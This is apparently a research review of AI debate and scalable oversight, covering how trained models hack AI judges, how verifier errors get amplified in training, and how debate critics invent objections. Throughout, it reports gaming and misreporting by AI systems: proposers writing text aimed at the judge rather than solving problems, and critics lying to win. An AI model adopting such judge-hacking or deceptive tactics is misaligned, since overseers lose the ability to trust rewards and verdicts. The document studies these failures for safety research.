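All these results are averages over claims that the experimenters assigned. A debater trained to win has a reason to steer the argument towards claims its judge gets wrong. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue, according to Carro and colleagues, that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and that a jury of varied judges could reduce this risk. To deceive a jury that votes, a debater needs a claim that most of the jurors get wrong.

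Suppose a debater can steer the argument to any of 1,000 claims, and each juror is wrong about 50 of them. With one juror, the debater has 50 claims to choose from. If jurors' errors are unrelated, a majority of three jurors is wrong about seven claims on average. With seven jurors, the average falls to about 0.2, so there is a good chance that the majority isn't wrong about any of the claims.

The jury of three is right about 99.3 percent of the claims, but a debater who can find one of the seven claims it gets wrong and steer the argument there will win every time. Safety against such a debater therefore depends on whether any claim within reach would deceive the jury, which average accuracy does not measure.

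Voudouris and colleagues also warn that a jury cannot correct biases its members share. If 20 of each juror's 50 errors come from the same outdated list, every juror will be wrong about those 20 claims, however large the jury is. Correlated errors also limit a panel's average accuracy, and this is the worst-case version of that limit. Carro and colleagues saw the same problem in panels of identical models, where voting preserved the majority's false belief and larger panels did not help. A developer choosing a jury would therefore do better to add one pharmacist who trained from a different source than ten who trained from the same one.

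None of these trials tested the worst case. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued for fixed statements and didn't know what the judge believed. In one test, Rahman and colleagues told the debaters which person the AI judge was playing. The judge was right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 percent when the debaters didn't know, so the information did no measurable harm. But both sides received it, and neither had learned from earlier debates which mistakes that judge makes. Khan and colleagues selected their debaters' speeches for persuasiveness, and the judges became more accurate. But each debater had to defend an assigned answer and could not steer the judge to a different claim.

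## Training against an AI judge that makes mistakes

Training can teach a model where its judge is weak, because the model answers thousands of questions and each verdict changes its weights. If the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model earns a reward whenever it gives one and becomes more likely to give another. The judge can therefore make more mistakes over time even if it never changes, because more of the answers it receives are the kind it misjudges.

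### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose a model answers questions about drug interactions. At first, 40 percent of its answers are right, and 1 percent are wrong answers that follow the outdated list. The judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 10 percent of other wrong answers, but it always accepts wrong answers that follow the list, because it learned from the pharmacists' 1,000 answers. In each round of training, the model learns to imitate the answers that the judge accepted, so each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

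| Rounds of training | Right answers | Wrong answers that follow the list | Answers the judge accepts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1% | 39% | 85% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 81% | 76% |
| 10 | 81% | 19% | 84% | 65% |
| 20 | 32% | 68% | 94% | 25% |
| 30 | 5% | 95% | 99% | 4% |

The other wrong answers almost disappear within three rounds. But the judge accepts the wrong answers on the list more often than it accepts right answers, so the ratio of listed wrong answers to right answers grows by a quarter each round. By round 17, the listed wrong answers outnumber the right ones. The share of accepted answers keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the judge's verdicts would think training was going well.

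Asking the judge several times solves only part of this problem, because the judge would still accept every wrong answer on the list. If its rejections of right answers are random, a majority of nine votes would accept right answers 98 percent of the time, and the wrong answers on the list would not overtake them until round 187. Averaging the votes, as Kenton and colleagues do with eight, makes the reward less noisy but doesn't delay the overtaking, because a right answer still earns 0.8 on average while a wrong answer from the list earns 1.

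### Which mistakes training amplifies

If the judge accepted every right answer too, the list's wrong answers would level off at one in 41 accepted answers, the same proportion as before training. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use a general version of this result as their starting point. When training maximises reward but penalises departures from the original model, the ideal outcome is

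π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Here π₀ is the original model's probability of giving answer y to question x, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Two answers with the same reward keep their original relative odds. On this account, a trained model keeps the original model's accepted errors but does not amplify them.

Actual training adjusts weights that all the questions share. To see what difference this makes, Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. The marking program accepted the right answer to each problem and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer but kept the number of marking errors constant. Before training, about 13 percent of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the figure was 2.5 percent when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer and 16 percent when all 64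 had the same one.

When the judge accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training pushes the shared weights towards that answer, and when it rejects the answer on other problems, training pushes them away. When each problem had separate weights, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference. The 16 percent figure averages ten runs that ended between 2 and 56 percent, so the rise above the starting level is not reliable at that setting. With a learning rate three times higher, which makes each update larger, all ten runs amplified the shared error.

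By this reasoning, the rest of the training data does little to reinforce a mistake about one pair of drugs, but all of it reinforces a way of writing that the judge trusts on every question. A developer who can fix only some of the judge's mistakes should start with those the model already exploits on many questions. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, two repairs removed the same number of marking errors, but the resulting models differed in accuracy by up to 38 percentage points.

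The effect of a marking error also depends on whether the behaviour it rewards tends to accompany good work. Egashira and colleagues tested marking programs that accepted any answer containing a certain short phrase. When the phrase tended to appear in wrong answers, training collapsed if the phrase was common at the start, but the phrase usually disappeared if it was rare. Rare phrases that tended to appear in right answers could spread, and accuracy then stalled. Replacing the faulty marking with correct marking at every tenth step mostly prevented a stall, but preventing a collapse required correct marking at every second step.

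Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition under which accepted errors gain ground. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let g, h and n be the directions in which the weights would have to move to make right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers more likely. Then q grows exactly when

(h − g) · (g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong answers over right ones. The second term is never negative and grows with q if the directions stay the same, so accepted errors can reinforce their own growth.

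Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from a record of the judge's verdicts, however long, which accepted answers are wrong. The record would have been the same if all the accepted answers had been right. To find the errors, someone has to check a sample of accepted answers against better information. The proof assumes a judge that never rejects a right answer, but the basic argument also applies to debate, since the training algorithm receives only the verdict. A developer who sees the judge accept more answers after a debate can't tell from that alone whether the answers have improved.

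### What happens without an opponent

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a four-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers. Training on those judgments raised the share of accepted answers from 72 to 94 percent, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 percent. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it is largest where the model performs poorly. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without written reasoning. When it could reason first, it was right 84 percent of the time before training and the gap was about 9 points.

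Judges from other companies accepted many of the same wrong answers. A panel of three judges from different model families, all of which had to approve an answer, accepted 44 percent of wrong answers before training and 55 percent afterwards. Training against the panel itself didn't solve the problem.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the model's was far more effective, cutting the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72 to 1 percent. This worked because the judge could solve about 93 percent of those problems itself. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its own error rate limits how often it can be fooled. That limit offers little protection on questions the judge can't answer, which are the ones debate is meant for.

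In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (October 2026) investigated whether the speed and extent of judge hacking depend on the judge's quality or on its lead over the model in training. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics in 12 combinations of model and judge. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. Wang measured a judge's quality by the probability that it scored a random right answer above a random wrong one. The table covers six combinations with the smaller model, which was right 33 percent of the time before training.

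| Judge | Judge's initial quality | Accuracy after 150 steps | Answers accepted, before and after | Resistance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 2% | 62% → 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 9% | 68% → 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 25% | 57% → 91% | 82% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 21% | 59% → 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 30% | 60% → 88% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 33% | 47% → 58% | 37% |

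The last column compares the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted late in training with the share at the start. A value of 0 percent means the share did not change, and 100 percent means the judge accepted every wrong answer late in training.

Across all 12 combinations, better judges lost less resistance (a rank correlation of −0.69). Within each family, the larger judge lost less, but size did not predict this well across families, as the last three rows show. Training against a judge never raised average accuracy by more than 4 points. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judge was at least partly responsible for that model's lack of progress. The smaller model made no clear gain even with this reward.

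The evidence about speed is weaker. The 3B Qwen judge reached the halfway point in its loss of resistance to the 0.5B model about 3.5 times sooner than the 7B judge did against the 1.5B model, even though the 3B judge had the greater lead over its model. If a greater lead protected a judge, the 3B judge should have lasted longer. But twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations, and only one included a judge smaller than the model. That judge could solve about as many problems as the model, so the study provides little evidence about a weak judge overseeing a much stronger model.

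### Early debate training

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show a clear improvement in a judge's accuracy from debate training. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model to argue about short stories that the judge could not read. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate debate transcripts. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge did not improve its accuracy.

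The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' success with the judge also carried over to another model, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests the consultants had learned what persuaded one particular judge.

In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, letting debaters reply to each other made judges only slightly more accurate. Judges were right 77 percent of the time with debate, and 75 percent when they read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. The researchers assigned each debater a side, so the experiment shows how well judges could choose between two answers, but not whether debate training teaches a model to give better ones.

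### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026, using the game described at the start of the report. The model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the new problems used for testing. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers compared several versions of training:

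- **Judge alone:** the judge sees the proposer's solution and nothing else.
- **Debate:** the judge also sees a critique.
- **Debate with a reply:** the proposer answers the critique before the judge votes.
- **Correct answers:** a program rewards the proposer for matching the known answer. This shows roughly how much the model could learn with perfect marking.

They measured the judge's quality by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

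MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 750 of 1,000 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 700 of those and 100 of the 250 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85 percent and its MCC is 0.58. If it later accepts 740 right solutions and 220 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 77 percent, but its MCC falls to 0.24. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in MCC during training.

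| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers, but the two-point difference is small. The researchers estimate a 99.9 percent probability that debate's peak is higher. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

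After the peak, training with the judge alone kept raising reward while accuracy and MCC fell. The proposer increasingly wrote text aimed at the judge instead of at solving the problem. One such habit appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions when training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and MCC remained stable for much longer. This stability is more useful than the extra two points because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

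The comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because debate also trained the proposer more slowly, which may itself delay hacking. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, changing only the learning rate determined whether some errors grew or shrank. A run with the judge alone at debate's learning rate would help show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

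Other changes to the game didn't help. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, hacking became faster. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly. In preliminary tests, using a critic that did not train alongside the proposer worked no better than using no critic.

### Weaker judges and new problems

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, a critic and a reply from the proposer each helped keep its verdicts reliable. They also limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The proposer quickly hacked this judge when there was no critic, but training with both a critic and a reply nearly matched the accuracy of debate with the normal judge.

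The judge's score started lower in that version but declined at about the same rate as the normal judge's. The researchers conclude that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a worse judge slows learning. This is encouraging for debate, because developers who have to use a weak judge may be able to compensate by adding another round of argument.

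The experiment also compared the models' rewards on training problems and new problems. Models rewarded for correct answers earned much higher rewards on the training problems. The gap was much smaller for models trained with an AI judge, with or without a critic. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened the gap a lot for models rewarded for correct answers, but only a little for models trained with a judge and no critic.

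A small gap usually means that a model has learned something general, which here may be a way to convince the judge. The judge may have the same weakness on every mathematics problem, even though each problem needs its own solution. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' finding that training amplifies errors shared by many questions. Kenton and colleagues warn that even a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could greatly affect how the model answers others.

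### Word limits and turn order

The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to trust long critiques. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse and gave similar accuracy. The critic could still reason privately at any length, but it lost reward in proportion to how far its critique exceeded the limit.

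Turn order also favours the critic, which can tailor its objection to the finished solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any objection. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues see some merit in this advantage, because only a very convincing solution will win. A word limit that stops the critic from overwhelming the judge may also stop it from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues consider judge hacking the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

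Giving the proposer the last word reduces the critic's advantage, and it helped the weakened judge reach better verdicts. But it also led the proposer to use more aggressive language in its reply, so the improvement didn't come from more honest debate. Another option is to have both sides write their final statements at the same time.

### Why other studies reached different results

Kenton and colleagues compare their findings with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. In those runs, the proposer's answers became more accurate. But the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers.

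Accuracy can rise even as verdicts get worse, because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and later accepts only 30 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Right answers still get more reward on average, though their advantage has fallen from 60 percentage points to 20. If the critic wins nearly every debate, however, that advantage almost disappears, which may be why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without word limits.

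A third group studied the question without changing any weights. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a method called best-of-N. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which took about 52,500 calls to the model. The researchers then imitated training by favouring the outputs that did best with the judge. If they draw n solutions at random from a pool of N and keep the one with the highest score, the solution with rank r (where rank N is the best) is chosen with probability

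(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the one the judge rates highest has a 2 percent chance of being selected with a single draw and an 18 percent chance with ten. The researchers could adjust this selection pressure separately for the proposer and the critic.

Without a critic, choosing solutions that the judge preferred lowered accuracy on programming problems. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this, but choosing the most damaging critiques brought almost no further gain. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming problems, because they were better at finding a specific input that made the program fail. A reply from the proposer improved accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

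A follow-up analysis by one of the researchers separated two ways that collecting many critiques could help. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably. Selecting the critiques that hurt the proposer most made little difference, except on programming problems when the proposer could reply. A single critique in a real training run wouldn't provide the benefit of averaging.

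| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hard competition mathematics | Easier mathematics, mostly solved at the start | Programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with private reasoning | Qwen3-30B, with reasoning limited to 768 tokens | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6, without private reasoning |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, usually with reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B, answering with one word |
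| Method | Many steps of reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection among finished outputs |
| Length of critiques | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Main result | Debate kept verdicts reliable | Answers improved while verdicts got worse | A critic helped, but optimising it added little |

The rules probably explain much of the difference between the two training studies. Wells and colleagues' critics could write several times as much as the DeepMind critics, and they always spoke last. In the longer version of the game, they sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in their final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Without word limits, the DeepMind critics would probably have hacked the judge in a similar way.

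The tasks also differed. Kenton and colleagues point out that, even before training, the model in the other study could already solve most of the problems and criticise solutions well. If most solutions are already right, the critic can win more debates only by persuading the judge to reject right ones. On harder problems, the critic has more real mistakes to find. The judges may matter as well, since an eight-billion-parameter model may be more easily swayed by a forceful critic than one that writes thousands of words of its own analysis. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Wells and colleagues' main results come from a single random seed.

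The DeepMind team and Arcadia Alignment disagree on whether the critic needs training, perhaps because their methods differ. A proposer trained with reinforcement learning has many steps to discover what an unchanging critic overlooks, whereas best-of-N only selects from solutions that the original model could already write. Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so it can't teach the proposer a habit that fools the judge on every question. Li and colleagues found that training was most likely to amplify errors of that kind. Arcadia Alignment says that training the critic may matter only under greater pressure or on harder questions, and its sample of 28 questions is too small to rule out modest benefits.

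### Does it matter if the critic misleads the judge?

In the DeepMind runs, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. It pointed out real gaps in solutions, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and exaggerated the importance of flaws. Telling it to be honest did not change what it learned, because its reward depended only on defeating the proposer.

Kenton and colleagues mostly don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the proposer's first answer ends up correct and well-behaved, because they discard the critic after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the best possible case whether or not the client is guilty. If real flaws are usually easier to attack than invented ones, the proposer's best strategy is still to give a sound answer.

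One of their tests supports this view. They instructed the critic to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge's verdicts got worse. But the proposer's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. Wells and colleagues' results also support this view, since their proposer improved despite the unfounded objections.

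However, the proposer and the critic share one set of weights, so discarding the critic removes its instructions but not what the model learned while playing that role. The blog post warns that rewarding an AI system for getting around its users' intentions could teach it that the ends justify the means. Rewarding a critic for lying could do the same. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception and similar behaviour to future work, and accurate mathematics answers don't show whether the training encourages such behaviour. Using separate weights for the two roles would reduce the risk but take twice as much memory.

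A misleading critic also makes training harder to monitor. The researchers had an answer key, so they knew their proposers were improving. Without one, as in open-ended research, a developer who saw the judge rejecting more answers couldn't tell whether the critic was finding more flaws or inventing them. The developer also couldn't rely on the same critic to check important answers after training, a use that Kenton and colleagues suggest for debate.

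Honest criticism may also be hard to teach with these judges. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used known answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. If so, developers will need a judge that responds more to evidence than to emphasis, as well as a better critic.

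## Errors in data about human values

Unlike mathematics problems, questions about values, such as whether patients who smoke should wait longer for a scarce drug, have no answer key. A developer who trains a model on people's answers to such questions can measure how often people agree, how confident they are and whether they give the same answer a week later, but none of these measurements shows whether the answers are right.

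People can still be mistaken about what they value, even if nothing makes a value judgment right except what people think. There are at least three ways this can happen:

- The judgment rests on a false fact.
- It conflicts with other judgments the same person makes.
- The person would reject it after reflection.

### A scarce drug and the patients who smoke

Suppose a health service has 100 doses of a drug and 150 patients who need it, 60 of whom smoke. The proposer says smokers should go to the back of the queue. All 90 non-smokers would then get a dose, and a smoker's chance of getting one would fall from two in three to one in six. The judge, a hospital manager, agrees at first, believing the drug works half as well in smokers.

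The critic cites a trial in which the drug worked equally well in both groups. The manager can look up the trial, so this part of the debate is an ordinary factual dispute. If the manager had no other reason for the rule, the verdict changes.

But the manager may also think that people who cause their own illness should wait. The critic then asks about a skier injured on a closed slope. The manager would treat the skier in the normal order. The manager can see that these judgments conflict without consulting an outside source, because both are the manager's own.

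The conflict doesn't show which judgment to give up. The manager could drop the rule about smokers, apply it to reckless skiers too, or find a difference between the two cases. If 100 managers heard this debate, 40 might drop the rule, 35 might extend it to skiers and 25 might draw a distinction. All 100 would be consistent, but 60 would still side with the proposer, so training would teach the model to put smokers last.

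Suppose a manager has the facts right and consistently holds that anyone who took a known risk should wait for treatment. The manager might abandon this principle after a month of talking to patients and reading about addiction. A critic could predict that change, but the manager can't check the prediction before giving a verdict in the debate. Because the reward depends on that verdict, the critic can lose even if the prediction is right.

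To correct this kind of error, a developer would have to specify what counts as reflection, including how long it lasts and whose arguments the judge hears. Some judges would then have to go through it so that the developer could compare their later views with the debaters' predictions. This would make the question a factual one about what people will come to think, but it works only if reflection leads to a stable answer. If managers who read patients' stories first usually drop the rule, and those who read the budget first usually keep it, there is no single later view to predict.

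*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes the same gap in ordinary training on human feedback, which captures what a supervisor wants at that moment instead of what they would want if they knew more and thought longer.

### Learning values from reasons

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, proposed using debate to close this gap. They suggested defining the right answer as the one a person would give if they had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. Debate is supposed to approximate it, with the debaters supplying the knowledge and pointing out the biases.

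Asking people "Do you prefer A or B?" mostly elicits a quick intuition, so Irving and Askell would also ask which option a person prefers in light of a particular argument. Small changes in wording can matter too. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Asking earlier players how much someone should return may reveal their community's norm, while asking how much most people return may not.

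Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. They cite the economist Robert Sugden's objection that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychology. If Sugden is right, removing someone's errors may not leave a consistent set of values. Irving and Askell hope debate can work anyway, because people can weigh arguments without having a consistent philosophy, but they don't consider this obvious.

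They also expect people to keep disagreeing after reflection. In that case, they want an AI system to choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or to wait while people deliberate further. They think inaction is usually a safe fallback, but it would not be one for the health service, because leaving 100 doses in a refrigerator also harms patients.

### Which people, and which questions

Irving and Askell compare debate judges to "superforecasters", the amateurs in psychologist Philip Tetlock's project who predicted world events better than many professionals. Similar research might find or train "superjudges". A developer could look for them by comparing each person's verdicts with those of other judges, experts, or people with more time to think.

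Researchers can test such a filter on factual questions with known answers. On value questions, a filter that keeps people who agree with the majority removes minority values along with mistakes. If most smokers on a panel object to the queue rule and most other members support it, the filter will mainly remove smokers. Irving and Askell warn that filters can introduce bias, and they ask whether people who judge well in one field judge well in others. That question matters especially for values, because developers can measure a judge's skill only where they know the answers.

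Developers would also choose questions carefully. People may reason better about "3 patients in 100" than about a 3 percent probability, so developers can use whichever wording leads to better answers. If people answer some kind of question badly however it is worded, developers can train the AI system not to answer it.

Irving and Askell called for experiments with people as both debaters and judge, since AI systems in 2019 could not debate well in ordinary language. The experimenters would need to know the right answer. The debaters would need practice at lying, since otherwise honest debaters might win only because their opponents lied badly. In one informal trial about theoretical computer science, a judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions throughout.

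One of Irving and Askell's proposals would test debate on questions with no known right answers. It builds on a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers, randomly giving them names that sounded white or African American, and found that the name affected the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate before a judge decides whether to call an applicant. Nobody knows which applicants deserve a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. For example, if changing only the name alters 12 decisions in 100 without debate and 4 in 100 with it, debate has reduced the bias.

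The method finds only the biases that experimenters think to test for. Varying the names, for example, would not reveal a prejudice against older applicants. The judges would also know that they were in an experiment, unlike the employers in the original study. Irving and Askell also suggest testing debates about gambles, because psychologists have catalogued many of the biases that affect how people choose between them.

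### When human judgment defines the right answer

The theorems on debate treat people's answers as correct, which avoids the need for an independent way to check answers about values. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this explicitly in their 2023 preprint, which discusses contracts "where correctness is defined by human judgement". They present debate as a less demanding substitute for "extremely extensive human reflection".

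The assumption is more reasonable for values than for facts. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in *Human AI complementarity*, call people "definitionally the source of information about human values". But they distinguish people's values from their answers, which can be wrong when people are rushed or lack expertise. The theorems use the answers, so if a false belief about the drug leads the manager to say that smokers should wait, the oracle returns the same "yes" as it would for a carefully considered view.

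The "extensive reflection" that debate replaces is a full run of the procedure M. It also differs from ordinary reflection because one answer changes in response to another only if M presents the relevant arguments and repeats the question.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for mistakes by the person checking an AI system's claim. In one example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts by testing one of its J requirements, chosen at random. If the organiser makes no mistake, this exposes a faulty schedule with a probability of at least 1/J. Given limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check, they can bound the chance of accepting a false claim. But their model covers only statements that are definitely true or false. Irving's ε has a similar limitation,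 because a share of wrong answers is defined only once someone specifies what makes an answer right.

Treating judgment as a single oracle also hides disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most oversight protocols assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, although experts may disagree about some of them. With value questions, splitting a problem into parts can produce a verdict that most people reject. Suppose three judges think that the queue rule is acceptable only if it is both fair and likely to save lives:

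| Judge | Is it fair? | Will it save lives? | Adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A procedure that takes the majority answer to each subquestion adopts the rule, although two of the three judges oppose it. In a debate, the critic would lose on whichever subquestion it contested. Amplification would also adopt the rule if it combined the majority answers. The combined verdict misrepresents what the group wants even if judges B and C have made no mistake.

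Bridgers and colleagues suggest a less mechanical process. Trained people would discuss a series of questions, and an AI system would turn their answers into a constitution (a set of written principles) with examples of how it would apply. People would criticise the draft, and the system could point out where their criticisms contradicted their earlier answers. This could expose conflicts like the one between smokers and skiers.

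A commenter doubted that the process would make people more accurate. People's conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone frames an argument, and some people may see their snap judgments as an important part of being human. The commenter preferred to look for a notion of human values robust to inconsistency and disagreement. A developer could try this by training only on verdicts that stay the same when the arguments come in a different order. That would remove some arbitrary answers, but it could leave the model with little guidance on contested questions.

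### Unfamiliar philosophical questions

In 2025, Wei Dai said in response to the safety case that debates could lead people into questions unlike any they had considered. A person might give a confused answer, or be persuaded by an argument that works like a jailbreak, an input that gets around a model's safeguards. Philosophical reasoning is the general remedy, but it is slow, and a model trained to imitate people may not learn it.

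One reply cited the safety case's plan to keep the questions similar and continue training during use. Dai answered that the problem can also arise during training, when a real person faces the strange question. More training can make a simulated judge more like that person, but it doesn't improve the person's answer.

Irving broadly shared the concern. He wanted protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from the questions people usually answer well, but acknowledged that such a system would not be competitive if the most important questions were all unfamiliar. He also suggested formalising part of a subject. People would check a precise specification against their judgment on familiar questions, and the specification would then replace some human answers on harder ones.

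Dai objected that nobody can quickly become confident that a philosophical formalisation is correct. Decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from data, both looked promising before philosophers found serious problems with them. Irving replied that both remain useful within limits, as Newtonian physics does. Even if people never learn the better theory, debaters could convince them that a question falls outside the old one's limits. The system would then decline to answer, which is acceptable only if people can do without the answer.

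Dai doubted that anyone can say where these philosophical theories stop working, and thought it would be disastrous to build a debate system that answered every physics question with Newton's laws. Dai also worried that philosophy depends on its history, because people accept bad arguments and are then hard to talk out of them, as the long split between analytic and continental philosophy suggests. People who make slow progress when left alone might not keep making it under pressure from systems trained to persuade.

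Irving's analogy is weaker for ethics than for physics. Physicists have measured the speeds and distances at which Newton's laws hold. Nobody has comparable measurements for the principle that people should bear the consequences of their own choices, and the examples that seem to refute it depend on the same intuitions that support it. Irving gave these problems a lower probability of causing failure than Dai did, but "not that low".

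Another participant thought the two were discussing different problems. On this view, some questions have answers that take a lot of work to find, and debate should help with those whether or not they are philosophical. Other questions, including most of ethics, have no true answer, and people have to weigh their intuitions. This participant agreed that choosing a bad way to deliberate could waste much of the future's value, but considered that separate from whether debate works. These issues are hard to separate in training, because a verdict on the queue rule rewards the model for its facts and its values together.

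### Debates with no answer key

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested AI debaters on subjective questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a year before some of them ran the trial with 507 people. They started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times and then in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's position stayed the same after the rewording. Each debater made three speeches of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

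Before some debates, the models received a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with their own view, then chose which side to argue. They often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when they had no description. The actual judge was instructed to be objective, so the result doesn't show whether switching would have helped persuade a judge like the one described.

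All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the view they had expressed beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a model's sincere view about values can come from faulty training data. If debaters share such a view and argue for it most persuasively, debate training will tend to strengthen it.

When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Rewarding the quality of arguments could therefore favour a different side from rewarding debate wins. The judge also tended to favour whoever spoke second when debaters took turns.

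The judge usually reached the same verdict on a question whichever models were debating. Agreement was 84.5 percent when the debaters wrote simultaneously, 85.9 percent when they took turns and 77.7 percent in consultancy. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's existing beliefs had a large influence. Some positions may also have had better arguments, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because no question had a known answer. The experiment also didn't use human judges or train any models.

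### Experiments from 2026

No experiment published in 2026 appears to have tested two-sided AI debates about moral questions with human judges. The closest training study, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), rewarded a small Google model for arguing well about moral dilemmas. The study used 156 dilemmas extracted from four classic novels. A logic program confirmed that in each dilemma, as formalised, the character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers and judged every pair in both orders. The answers it judged better argued earned more reward.

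| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
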